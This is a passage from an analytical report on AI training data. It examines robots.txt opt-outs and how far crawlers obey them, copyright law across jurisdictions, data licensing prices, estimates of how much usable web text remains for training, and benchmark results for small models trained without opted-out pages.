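In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, makes two main criticisms. The first is that the opt-out may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF working group decides. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 individual drafts each year, but four of the largest companies in search and AI have promised to use this one. The second is that the signal omits too much. A site cannot use it to allow search while refusing AI training, although the working group had mostly agreed on a definition of search and the backers included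 the companies that run almost the entire web search market. The signal also doesn't cover the use of pages in AI answers, where Cooper thinks the industry's attention has moved.

Publishers' representatives also object that the four companies have not promised to avoid text from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl, which matters more for a forecast. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, makes this point and calls the signal "window dressing". Meta has not committed to the signal.

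If the four companies do what they have announced, one group in robots.txt will apply to all of them, so an owner who would once have blocked only OpenAI will also refuse Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. More refusals would then apply to each developer, but it is unclear how many tokens each would lose, because the companies may still have the same text from elsewhere.

### What crawlers do when a site says no

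*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt. In early 2025, the researchers, working at Duke University, used four robots.txt files in turn on a busy site that the university controlled, each for two weeks. The first, the site's original file, disallowed only three minor paths. The second specified a 30-second wait between requests. The third disallowed everything except one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two files exempted eight crawlers, mostly those of search engines such as Google and Bing.

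For each rule, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of a crawler's behaviour that complied. Under the full ban, for example, crawlers were allowed to request only the robots.txt file, so a crawler that requested that file in 40 of its 100 requests would score 40%.

| Crawler | Operator | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
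| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Average over all categories of bot | | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

The averages support Kim and colleagues' headline finding that bots obey strict rules less often than mild ones. But those averages include link-preview tools, generic download scripts and browsers under automatic control, many of which never check robots.txt. Many crawlers also wait 30 seconds between requests by default, which raises measured compliance with the mildest rule, the 30-second delay. Crawlers that gather AI training data showed a different pattern, scoring 56.0% as a group on the delay, 35.2% on the single-folder rule and 77.1% on the full ban. ByteDance, which had made no promise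 to respect robots.txt, lowered the full-ban figure, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed completely.

GPTBot's poor score on the partial rule probably matters little to a forecast, since reputable news sites that name an AI crawler nearly always block it from the whole site. The perfect scores come from two weeks on one university website and cover only bots that gave their real names, so a developer that bought its text from an anonymous scraping company would have appeared to comply fully. The researchers also suspected impersonation, in which other bots used a famous crawler's name, for 18 bots, though usually in only a handful of requests.

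Figures from 2026 seem less encouraging. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that site owners had disallowed, PPC Land reports. ScalePost, a firm that tracks how AI systems use publishers' sites, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, but that is still 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler needs the file only about once a day. Some of the crawlers may still have ignored it, but the percentage doesn't show whether they did.

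The TollBit figure concerns page fetchers, which should be treated separately from training crawlers. When someone asks ChatGPT about a web page, a program called ChatGPT-User may retrieve it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of this program, on the grounds that a fetch requested by a user is not automatic crawling. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reported in August that the program was reaching sites that had disallowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, committed in February 2026 that its equivalent, Claude-User, and its other two crawlers would follow robots.txt. Publishers whose refusals are ignored have a real grievance, but these fetches should not count as breaches when estimating h, because developers do not assemble trillions of pretraining tokens by fetching pages for individual users'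 questions.

Google is the hardest company to check. Its ordinary search crawler collects the pages, and Google-Extended only controls what Google does with them later, so outsiders cannot test whether Google respects a training refusal. Blocking that crawler is impractical for most sites. In *Google's AI advantage*, Cloudflare, which wants Google to use separate crawlers, quotes the UK's Competition and Markets Authority as saying that "publishers have no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled".

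The same difficulty came up when technical experts, publishers and AI companies met in Washington in September 2024 to discuss opt-outs. The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) says the most noted reason for distrust was that there was no way to monitor compliance. The participants nevertheless left audits and enforcement out of the first round of standards work. The only evidence is therefore the crawlers' behaviour, which supports a high compliance rate for the named training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic but no confident estimate for Google.

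### Where the law backs a refusal

The European Union gives an opt-out the clearest legal force. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for patterns. Under Article 4(3), that permission ends if the rightholder has appropriately reserved this use, which for online content can be done "by machine-readable means". Article 53 of the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy to identify and respect such reservations. This duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers for breaches from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

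The Act's preamble extends the duty to any model sold in the EU, wherever the training took place. If that holds, a refusal on a European or American website applies to a developer who trains in Texas. But a preamble is not binding in the way an article is, and a company could argue that only American copyright law governs copying in the United States.

The Code of Practice for these developers, published in July 2025, makes the duty more concrete. It is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. Cooper writes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed, and that signatories commit to following sites' machine-readable preferences. The code specifically mentions robots.txt. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the original signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter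 on safety and security, which does not cover copyright.

A German case tested what "machine-readable" means. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a nonprofit that had assembled billions of links to images with their captions for AI training. LAION had copied one of his pictures from a stock-photo site whose terms banned automated programs. A Hamburg court dismissed the suit in 2024, though it suggested that terms in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can read them. The city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. It found that the ban was not machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021, because nobody had shown that the technology of the time could reliably detect such a ban.

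The appeal ruling is a good reason to leave terms of service out of the central estimate of the restricted share. The 45% figure for C4 rests on such terms, and C4's pages date from 2019 or earlier. But the ruling's reasoning depends on when the copy was made. A language model can now read a page of legal terms for a fraction of a cent, so a court could well rule the opposite way on a copy made in 2026. Such a ruling is the most plausible legal route to a very large restricted share.

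American law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). Courts decide whether training on a copyrighted work is "fair use", a defence that depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on the question in the same week. William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that storing millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but added that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. The authors lost partly because they hadn't presented evidence for that argument.

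Neither case involved a website's opt-out. Ziff Davis, which owns technology and games sites, raised that issue when it accused OpenAI of circumventing its robots.txt files. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim in December 2025, reasoning that robots.txt is a request for crawlers to stay away and does not control access. In the United States, then, honouring robots.txt is mostly voluntary. Consistent with this, OpenAI published a post called *Fair use benefits everyone* on the same day it promised to support the shared signal.

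Anthropic's settlement with the authors in Alsup's case is the largest payment so far, but it is weaker evidence that training data will become scarce than people often assume. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. If an average book has 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, the books held around 67 billion tokens in total, which is 0.16% of the 41 trillion in the first section's example. The company paid because of how it had obtained the books. Alsup had already ruled that it was lawful to buy printed copies, scan them and train on the scans.

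The UK allows text mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, but writers and musicians fiercely opposed the plan. Under current law, a developer can still train a model abroad and offer it in Britain, because the High Court held in November 2025 that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The court later allowed the photo agency Getty Images to appeal on this point.

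Competition law has given British publishers more immediate protection. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to provide "effective tools" for keeping content out of its generative AI services and AI search features. Fortune (2026) reports that publishers must also be able to refuse the use of their content to fine-tune models, and that the order protects anyone whose web content can be seen in Britain. The main obligations took legal force on December 3, 2026, so Google's compliance with them in Britain is no longer voluntary.

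Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, by contrast, permits copying for data analysis, commercial or not, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. It contains no opt-out, so for most web pages a robots.txt rule has no effect under Japanese law. Under 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, however, the exception may not cover a developer that gets around a technical block to copy material its owner plans to sell as a database.

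A frontier developer that sells its models worldwide will probably follow the rules of the strictest large market, because keeping one training set for Europe and another for everyone else would double an enormous cost. This suggests that developers will honour most refusals for pages they crawl from now on, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to do so for pages they already hold.

### Old copies stay where they are

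A new robots.txt rule does not remove pages that a developer has already collected, and the law may not require their removal either. Article 4(2) of the EU directive lets a developer keep lawful copies for as long as text mining requires, but whether a later reservation of rights ends that permission is unsettled. Nottingham and Krishnan report a related concern from the Washington workshop that opt-out rules favour the developer, because content with no stated preference, such as pages written before language models were widely known, stays available.

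Suppose a site has published at a steady rate since the start of 2006 and blocked AI crawlers at the start of 2024, and a developer has complete copies of everything published before the block. By the end of 2026, the developer will lack three of the site's 21 years of text, or 14%. By the end of 2030, it will lack seven of 25 years, or 28%. The missing share grows slowly and consists of the site's most recent text.

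Old archives therefore favour established developers, though less than people often assume. A company founded in 2026 can still download Common Crawl's older archives, but it can't get the pages that Common Crawl missed and that Google, Microsoft or OpenAI collected for themselves before 2023. Search companies also have a continuing advantage over newcomers, because publishers who need search traffic must keep letting those companies' crawlers in.

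This asymmetry makes opt-outs less important for forecasts of frontier capability. The companies with the most extensive archives build the most capable models, so a rule that handicaps everyone else doesn't directly slow the frontier. It could have an indirect effect by reducing competition, but it would be hard to predict when.

### Refusals that are for sale

Many publishers who refuse AI training would accept it at a price. The largest known deals have been with owners of news, books and forum posts:

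| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half to the author |
| The New York Times and Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

All four prices come from press reports, and most cover more than training. News Corp's deal, for instance, also lets OpenAI show News Corp journalism in its answers. The share of each price that pays for pretraining is unknown and may be small.

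Books give the clearest price per token. At $5,000 for 133,000 tokens, HarperCollins's text costs about $37,500 per million tokens, and the Anthropic settlement works out at about $22,500. At the lower rate, buying 12% of a 41-trillion-token training set would cost about $110 billion. No developer would pay that for ordinary web pages, and few of their owners would expect it. Licences can restore access to a newspaper archive or a large forum, but there is no market for licensing millions of small sites one by one.

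In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl, in which a site responds to a crawler with a demand for payment instead of the page. A year later it dropped the charge per crawl and switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. This fits Cooper's view that the commercial argument has moved from the use of content in training to its use in answers. A publisher can measure how often an assistant cites it, but nobody can tell it what its pages contributed to a finished model.

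Publishers also have a reason to make deals with AI developers. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. The British competition authority expects its order to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google, which implies more and better-paid deals. Under such deals, a publisher's refusal keeps its text only from developers who can't afford to pay.

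### How much refused text does a frontier developer lose?

The fraction h can be split into parts that are easier to judge separately:

h = a × o × [(1 − n) × m₁ + n × m₂]

Here a is the share of refused tokens whose owners have refused this developer, and o is the rate at which its crawlers obey. The variable n is the fraction of those tokens that appeared after the site closed to crawlers. For the older text, m₁ is the fraction of which the developer has no usable copy. For the newer text, m₂ is the fraction it can't get from Common Crawl, a licence, or another site with the same text.

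| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that apply to this developer (a) | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Obedience (o) | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Text published after the site closed (n) | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Older text with no usable copy (m₁) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Newer text unavailable elsewhere (m₂) | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| **Refused tokens really lost (h)** | **2%** | **15%** | **59%** |

These inputs are judgements, some better founded than others. The starting point for a is the 2024 audit. Of the restricted tokens from C4's biggest suppliers, about 93% came from sites that blocked OpenAI, 48% from sites that blocked Anthropic and 35% from sites that blocked Google's AI training. News sites have since added many of the missing names, and the shared signal could bring the figure close to 100% for every developer that reads it. The values for o are based on Kim and colleagues' test, with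 a small allowance for mistakes. The value for n comes from the steady-publishing example.

The two values for missing text, m₁ and m₂, are the weakest. Low values of m₂ suit ordinary sites, most of which leave Common Crawl open even when they block other crawlers. Higher values suit news publishers, who block Common Crawl about as often as they block OpenAI. The low case for m₁ is a developer that keeps and uses everything it has, and the high case is one that deletes half the older text from sites that now refuse.

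Combined with the restricted shares from the previous section (8%, 12% and 20%), these values remove about 0.2%, 1.8% and 12% of the available text. An AI company's representative at the Washington workshop was unworried by opt-outs because "there are plenty of tokens available", and the central case supports that view for total volume. The losses are larger for pages published after a site has closed, where h is a × o × m₂, or 14%, 46% and 80%. In the central case, a developer could keep nearly all of its old text but lose close to half of what refusing sites publish from now on.

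The treatment of old copies affects the result more than anything else in the table. If a court or regulator made developers delete all their old copies of pages from sites that now refuse them, m₁ would rise to 100%, and the central estimate of h would rise from 15% to 70% even if the number of sites that refuse stayed the same.

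## How much usable text is left, and when would training sets reach it?

The most widely used estimate of the stock of usable public text is about 300 trillion tokens, roughly eight times the largest training set that a developer is known to have disclosed. It comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who expected in their 2024 revision that language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and the developers who publish their token counts are still far from the limit. The companies with the largest training runs don't publish theirs and could be much closer.

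### Counting the pages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated three quantities of text, before any allowance for quality.

| Body of text | Tokens | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | Pages in the archive × text per page |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | Pages in Google's index × text per page |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | Text written per internet user, added up over the years |

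Common Crawl is the easiest source to count because its archive is public. It held about 75 billion distinct web addresses, averaging about 1,700 tokens per page.

Google doesn't say how many pages it has indexed, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number. They measured the share of RefinedWeb pages containing each of 100 words, from common to rare, then searched Google for each word and noted the number of results. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

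This method could overestimate the size of the web because it uses Google's search API, which reported about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. It could also underestimate the size because it depends on how much of the web is in English. That share is about 45% in Common Crawl, but one observatory of online languages puts it at 20%, which would make the web 2.25 times as large as estimated.

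For the whole web, including pages behind logins that no search engine lists, they assumed that the average internet user writes the same amount every year:

S(y) = D₀ × the sum, over all years up to y, of (users in that year ÷ users in the reference year)

S(y) is the text accumulated by year y, and D₀ is the amount written in the reference year. The number of users is the world's population times the share of people online, which follows an S-shaped curve. This model fitted Reddit's posting history better than exponential growth or a plain S-curve did. Developers can't reach most of the web, so the forecast uses the indexed web.

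Google's index showed no steady growth over the previous decade, even though the number of internet users kept rising. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may offset new pages, since 2–16% of links break each year, or that Google may cap its index to save money. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) projected that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030. Training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the added text in under six months, so the growth of the web hardly affects the forecast.

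### From raw text to usable text

Two adjustments turn the 510 trillion raw tokens into the estimate of 300 trillion. The first removes text that is too low in quality to train on. The second allows for repetition, because a model can train on the same text several times and still improve, though each pass helps less. According to Villalobos and colleagues, repetition expands the stock by a factor of two to five.

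Together, the adjustments for quality and repetition multiply the raw figure by about 0.6. If repetition multiplies the usable text by two to five, the quality filter must keep between 12% and 29% of the raw text. That would leave 60–150 trillion unique usable tokens, and the rest of the 300 trillion would be repeats. The 90% interval for the 300 trillion figure is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

### When demand meets supply

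Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand by averaging two projections. The one based on past growth leaves out GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra because neither company reports the size of its training set. They inferred from the two models' estimated compute, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that each was trained on around 13 trillion tokens, close to the largest training sets disclosed at the time.

The compute-based projection extends the growth between 2010 and 2022 but allows for limits on electricity, chips and money. The two projections stay close until about 2030, when the compute-based one starts to slow.

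The median forecast is that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028. By then the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens, and the run would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (the last row of the compute table in the first section). The forecast's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

Overtraining brings the date forward because it uses more text for the same compute. Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of k multiplies the size of the training set by the square root of k, so fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times the text. At 2.4-fold growth a year, training sets would reach the limit of usable text 11 months sooner, which moves the median from 2028 to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times the text and moves the median forward by 2.6 years, to 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version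 of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, or roughly tenfold overtraining.

How far should a developer go? Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a company that chooses its model size, training set and price to maximise profit. Demand for the model's output is

I = I₀ × (reducible loss)^−r × P^−h

where the reducible loss is the part that a bigger model or more text could remove, and P is the price. A high r means that customers care a lot about quality, and a high h means that they care a lot about price. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable ratio is close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Raising h to 2 makes fivefold overtraining the best choice, and with r = 10 and h = 2.4 the best choice is about a hundredfold for a run the size of GPT-4's. These values are assumptions about customers, chosen to show the range of outcomes, so the model can't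 say which outcome to expect.

By the same arithmetic, doubling or halving the estimated stock moves the date by less than ten months, and the entire 90% interval, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, covers only 2.6 years of growth. The date depends much more on how fast training sets grow than on the size of the stock.

Progress could continue for a time after the stock of text is used up, because a developer could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. By the corrected Chinchilla law from the first section, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens at the 20:1 ratio has about 0.023 of reducible loss, with 0.0126 due to the model's limited size and 0.0106 due to limited text. Enlarging the model reduces only the part due to size. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that undertraining could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute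 under normal scaling, though the actual compute needed would be much greater. They estimate that it could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years.

### Why the 2022 forecast was so much earlier

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the forecast, gave median dates in 2024 for when high-quality text would run out, under both projections of demand. For low-quality text, such as ordinary user posts, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

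Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text by looking at what developers were using. Three well-known training sets were about half scraped web content, with books, scientific papers, news and code making up most of the rest. They estimated how many digitised books, papers and public code files existed, assumed that these would make up 30–50% of an ideal training set, and calculated a total of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 12 trillion tokens.

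Two findings from 2023 raised this estimate. The RefinedWeb paper found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which increased the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which added the factor of two to five for repetition. Multiplying 12 trillion tokens by both factors gives 120–300 trillion, so the two findings can account for nearly all of the revision.

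The 2022 forecast predicted demand well. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which passed the forecast's limit in the predicted year. This caused no visible shortage because the limit was wrong. That same month, a Stanford report still repeated Epoch AI's projection that text could run out by the end of the year. The report's leader told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

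The 300 trillion figure therefore depends on current filtering and training methods as well as on the web itself. Better methods raised it about 25-fold in two years and could raise it again. It would fall if training on the same text many times failed at larger scales.

### A second count

In 2024 the blog Educating Silicon added up the world's text source by source and estimated that high-quality web text in all languages comes to 60–160 trillion tokens. This nearly matches the 60–150 trillion of unique text implied by Epoch AI's figures, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the blog describes the reasoning behind its number as "extremely crude". It had also first assumed that Common Crawl contained nearly all the useful pages, until readers pointed out that it doesn't.

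The blog's figures for Common Crawl are firmer. FineWeb, the filtered English collection, has 15 trillion tokens, and pages of similar quality in other languages would add about 18 trillion. A developer who relies on Common Crawl therefore has about 33 trillion filtered tokens, including duplicates. Most of FineWeb is duplicated text, which its makers kept because removing all of it made models worse. Without duplicates, FineWeb has 3–4 trillion tokens. Reaching 100 trillion or more takes a much larger crawl, like those Google and Microsoft have for their search engines.

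### Have training sets kept growing?

Many developers who release their models for download also publish the number of training tokens. The last column below shows how big the largest training set would have been at each date if it had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
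| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | about 9 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 27 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30, including images | 36 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 | 45 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 15 on top of K2's, including images | 69 |
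| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 | 100 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | 12.5 | 116 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8 | 116 |

Most of the figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's database, but the figure for Kimi K2 comes from *Kimi K2* (2025). Of the later figures, the one for Kimi K2.5 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the rest come from the developers' reports: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

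Training sets grew as projected for exactly a year, from Llama 3 to Qwen3, whose training set was 2.4 times as large. No later model in the table had a larger one, and by mid-2026 DeepSeek's training set was a third of the projected size.

Developers count tokens differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable. Motif's software can merge several words into a single token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by other developers' counts. Epoch AI's database also seems to mix token counts with word counts. Its figure of 6.8 trillion for Nemotron-4 is probably in words, and the table above converts it to tokens. These differences are far too small to explain a threefold gap.

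Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for download in August 2025. That figure would close the gap if it were right, but it would be risky to build a forecast on it. It looks like a calculation from the model's estimated compute, and the database lists only 23 trillion for a smaller version released the same day. OpenAI has not published a count for either model.

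The largest training sets contain 30–36 trillion tokens, close to the 33 trillion available from filtered Common Crawl. This would fit a shortage of text, but the match may well be chance, because training sets also include code, scientific papers and text written by models. Some developers had text to spare. SK Telecom planned a first training stage of about 8 trillion tokens but stopped at 6.4 trillion. About 70% of Motif's training set came from data that Nvidia had prepared for its Nemotron models, so even a small company can get trillions of filtered tokens without running its own crawler.

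Limited computing power is a better explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces the compute needed to train it. By the 6ND formula, counting only those 49 billion parameters, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of data for that much compute is only 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used more than five times as many, so it was already overtraining the model heavily and had little reason to add more text.

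The pause in the growth of training sets doesn't seem to have limited the models much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on slightly less text than Alibaba had used a year earlier, yet by DeepSeek's own assessment it trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months.

The companies at the frontier have far more compute, and their token counts are secret. Developers of open models don't always disclose their training data either. DeepLearning.AI, the publisher of *The Batch*, reported in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* that Moonshot had not disclosed the model's training data when it launched in July 2026. Outsiders can therefore only estimate token counts from compute. If compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest runs should now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would need 129 trillion tokens at the ratio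 of 20 tokens per parameter. With fivefold overtraining, it would need 289 trillion, nearly the entire estimated stock.

That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, expects the growth of human-written training data to slow as developers put more compute into teaching models to reason. It estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own. Closed developers could be using anywhere from 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did, to the 289 trillion calculated above.

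The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate. *AI in 2030* gives 2.7-fold a year for frontier language models, and Epoch AI's database page gives 3.7-fold for language models in general since 2010. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, training sets would have reached 300 trillion by August 2026 at the faster rate, and would reach it in September 2027 at 2.4-fold a year. If developers instead resumed 2.4-fold growth today from 36 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion in spring 2029. Disclosed training sets therefore suggest a date in the later half of the 2026–2032 window, but they leave out the closed companies' training sets, which is a large gap.

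Epoch AI has barely changed its estimate of the stock since 2024. In *AI in 2030*, it still puts the stock between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens and says training runs might use all of it before 2030. The research listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page from April to November 2026 is mainly about chips, data centres and the cost of running models, and includes no new estimate of the stock.

### What the estimate leaves out

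Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 510 trillion tokens includes text from sites that refuse AI training. Nearly all of these sites are in Google's index, because most of their owners still want search traffic. Subtracting them would reduce the stock by less than 2% under the previous section's central estimate, far less than the uncertainty in the page count alone. The 510 trillion figure also doesn't account for the growing number of pages that AI has written.

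Private text is a much larger omission. Villalobos and colleagues exclude it because training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and invite lawsuits, and because the text is split among rival companies. The table below covers private text, along with books, recordings and other sources that a web crawl mostly misses.

| Stock | Tokens (trillions) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
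| Public code | 0.8 | Educating Silicon |
| Academic papers | 1 | Educating Silicon |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 | Educating Silicon |
| Books scanned by Google | 4.8 | Educating Silicon |
| Every distinct book ever published | 21 | Educating Silicon |
| Speech in YouTube videos | 7 | Educating Silicon |
| Speech in TikTok videos | 4.9 | Educating Silicon |
| Podcasts, radio and television archives | 1.4 | Educating Silicon |
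| Facebook posts | 100–140 | Both |
| Stored instant messages | 650 to over 1,000 | Both |
| Stored email | 1,200 | Educating Silicon |
| Email written in one year | 625 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Images | A few hundred | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Video | About 1,000 | Villalobos and colleagues |

The public text in this table comes to only about 39 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Qwen3's training set. That covers all the books ever published, along with the papers, code, court documents and transcribed speech. Much of it is also hard to get. US federal courts charge ten cents a page, so a full copy of their records would cost around a billion dollars. These sources could improve a model's knowledge of law or science, but they would postpone a general shortage only briefly.

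Private text is many times larger, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding closed platforms and instant messages to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Their figure for messages is probably too low, because they counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens instead of about seven, but correcting it would add only a few months. Meta, which has the most private text, reportedly used none of its users' data for Llama 3.

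Images and video could make a bigger difference, depending on how many text tokens they count as. Villalobos and colleagues counted an image, or a second of video, as 30 tokens, a midpoint between an estimate of the information in an image (about three tokens) and the hundreds of tokens that image-processing software typically uses. They concluded that images and video would not change the forecast much. Their video total seems to contain an arithmetic error. They give 100 trillion tokens, but a trillion seconds uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, makes 300 trillion.

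Epoch AI has since become more optimistic. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* suggested that images, audio and video might triple the available data, and *AI in 2030* raised this to ten times or more. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in data would delay the point at which they exhaust it by 2.6 years, but only if models learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) offers some support, finding that training on text and images together improved a model's abilities in both. A model can learn how objects move and what places look like from video, but it is unlikely to learn much contract law that way.

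## What does a model lose when opted-out pages are removed?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained without opted-out pages does about as well on broad tests of knowledge and common sense as one trained with them. The clearest loss so far is in medicine. Models this small can't store many rare facts, so these results are much weaker evidence about frontier models.

The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training text included opted-out pages. Fan and colleagues, who introduced the term, measured it in two ways. The exact method is to train both models from scratch. The other method, which uses less compute, is to take a model trained without the opted-out pages and finish its training twice, once with some of those pages and once without.

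### Ten tests and no clear gap

Fan and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens each. The first used text from all of FineWeb-Edu, and the second used the version without opted-out sites, which is 8% smaller. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which shrank the dataset by about another 4%. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

| Test | Subject | All pages | No opted-out pages | No news sites either |
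|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
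| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| **Reported average** | | **42.5** | **42.8** | **42.6** |

The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande. Without that test, the model trained on all pages averages 41.4, the second model 41.1 and the third 41.4. (The third column's ten scores average nearly 42.8, not 42.6.) Differences this small are probably noise. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the model trained with the most pages removed got the highest score.

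Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a gap. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and all three models scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

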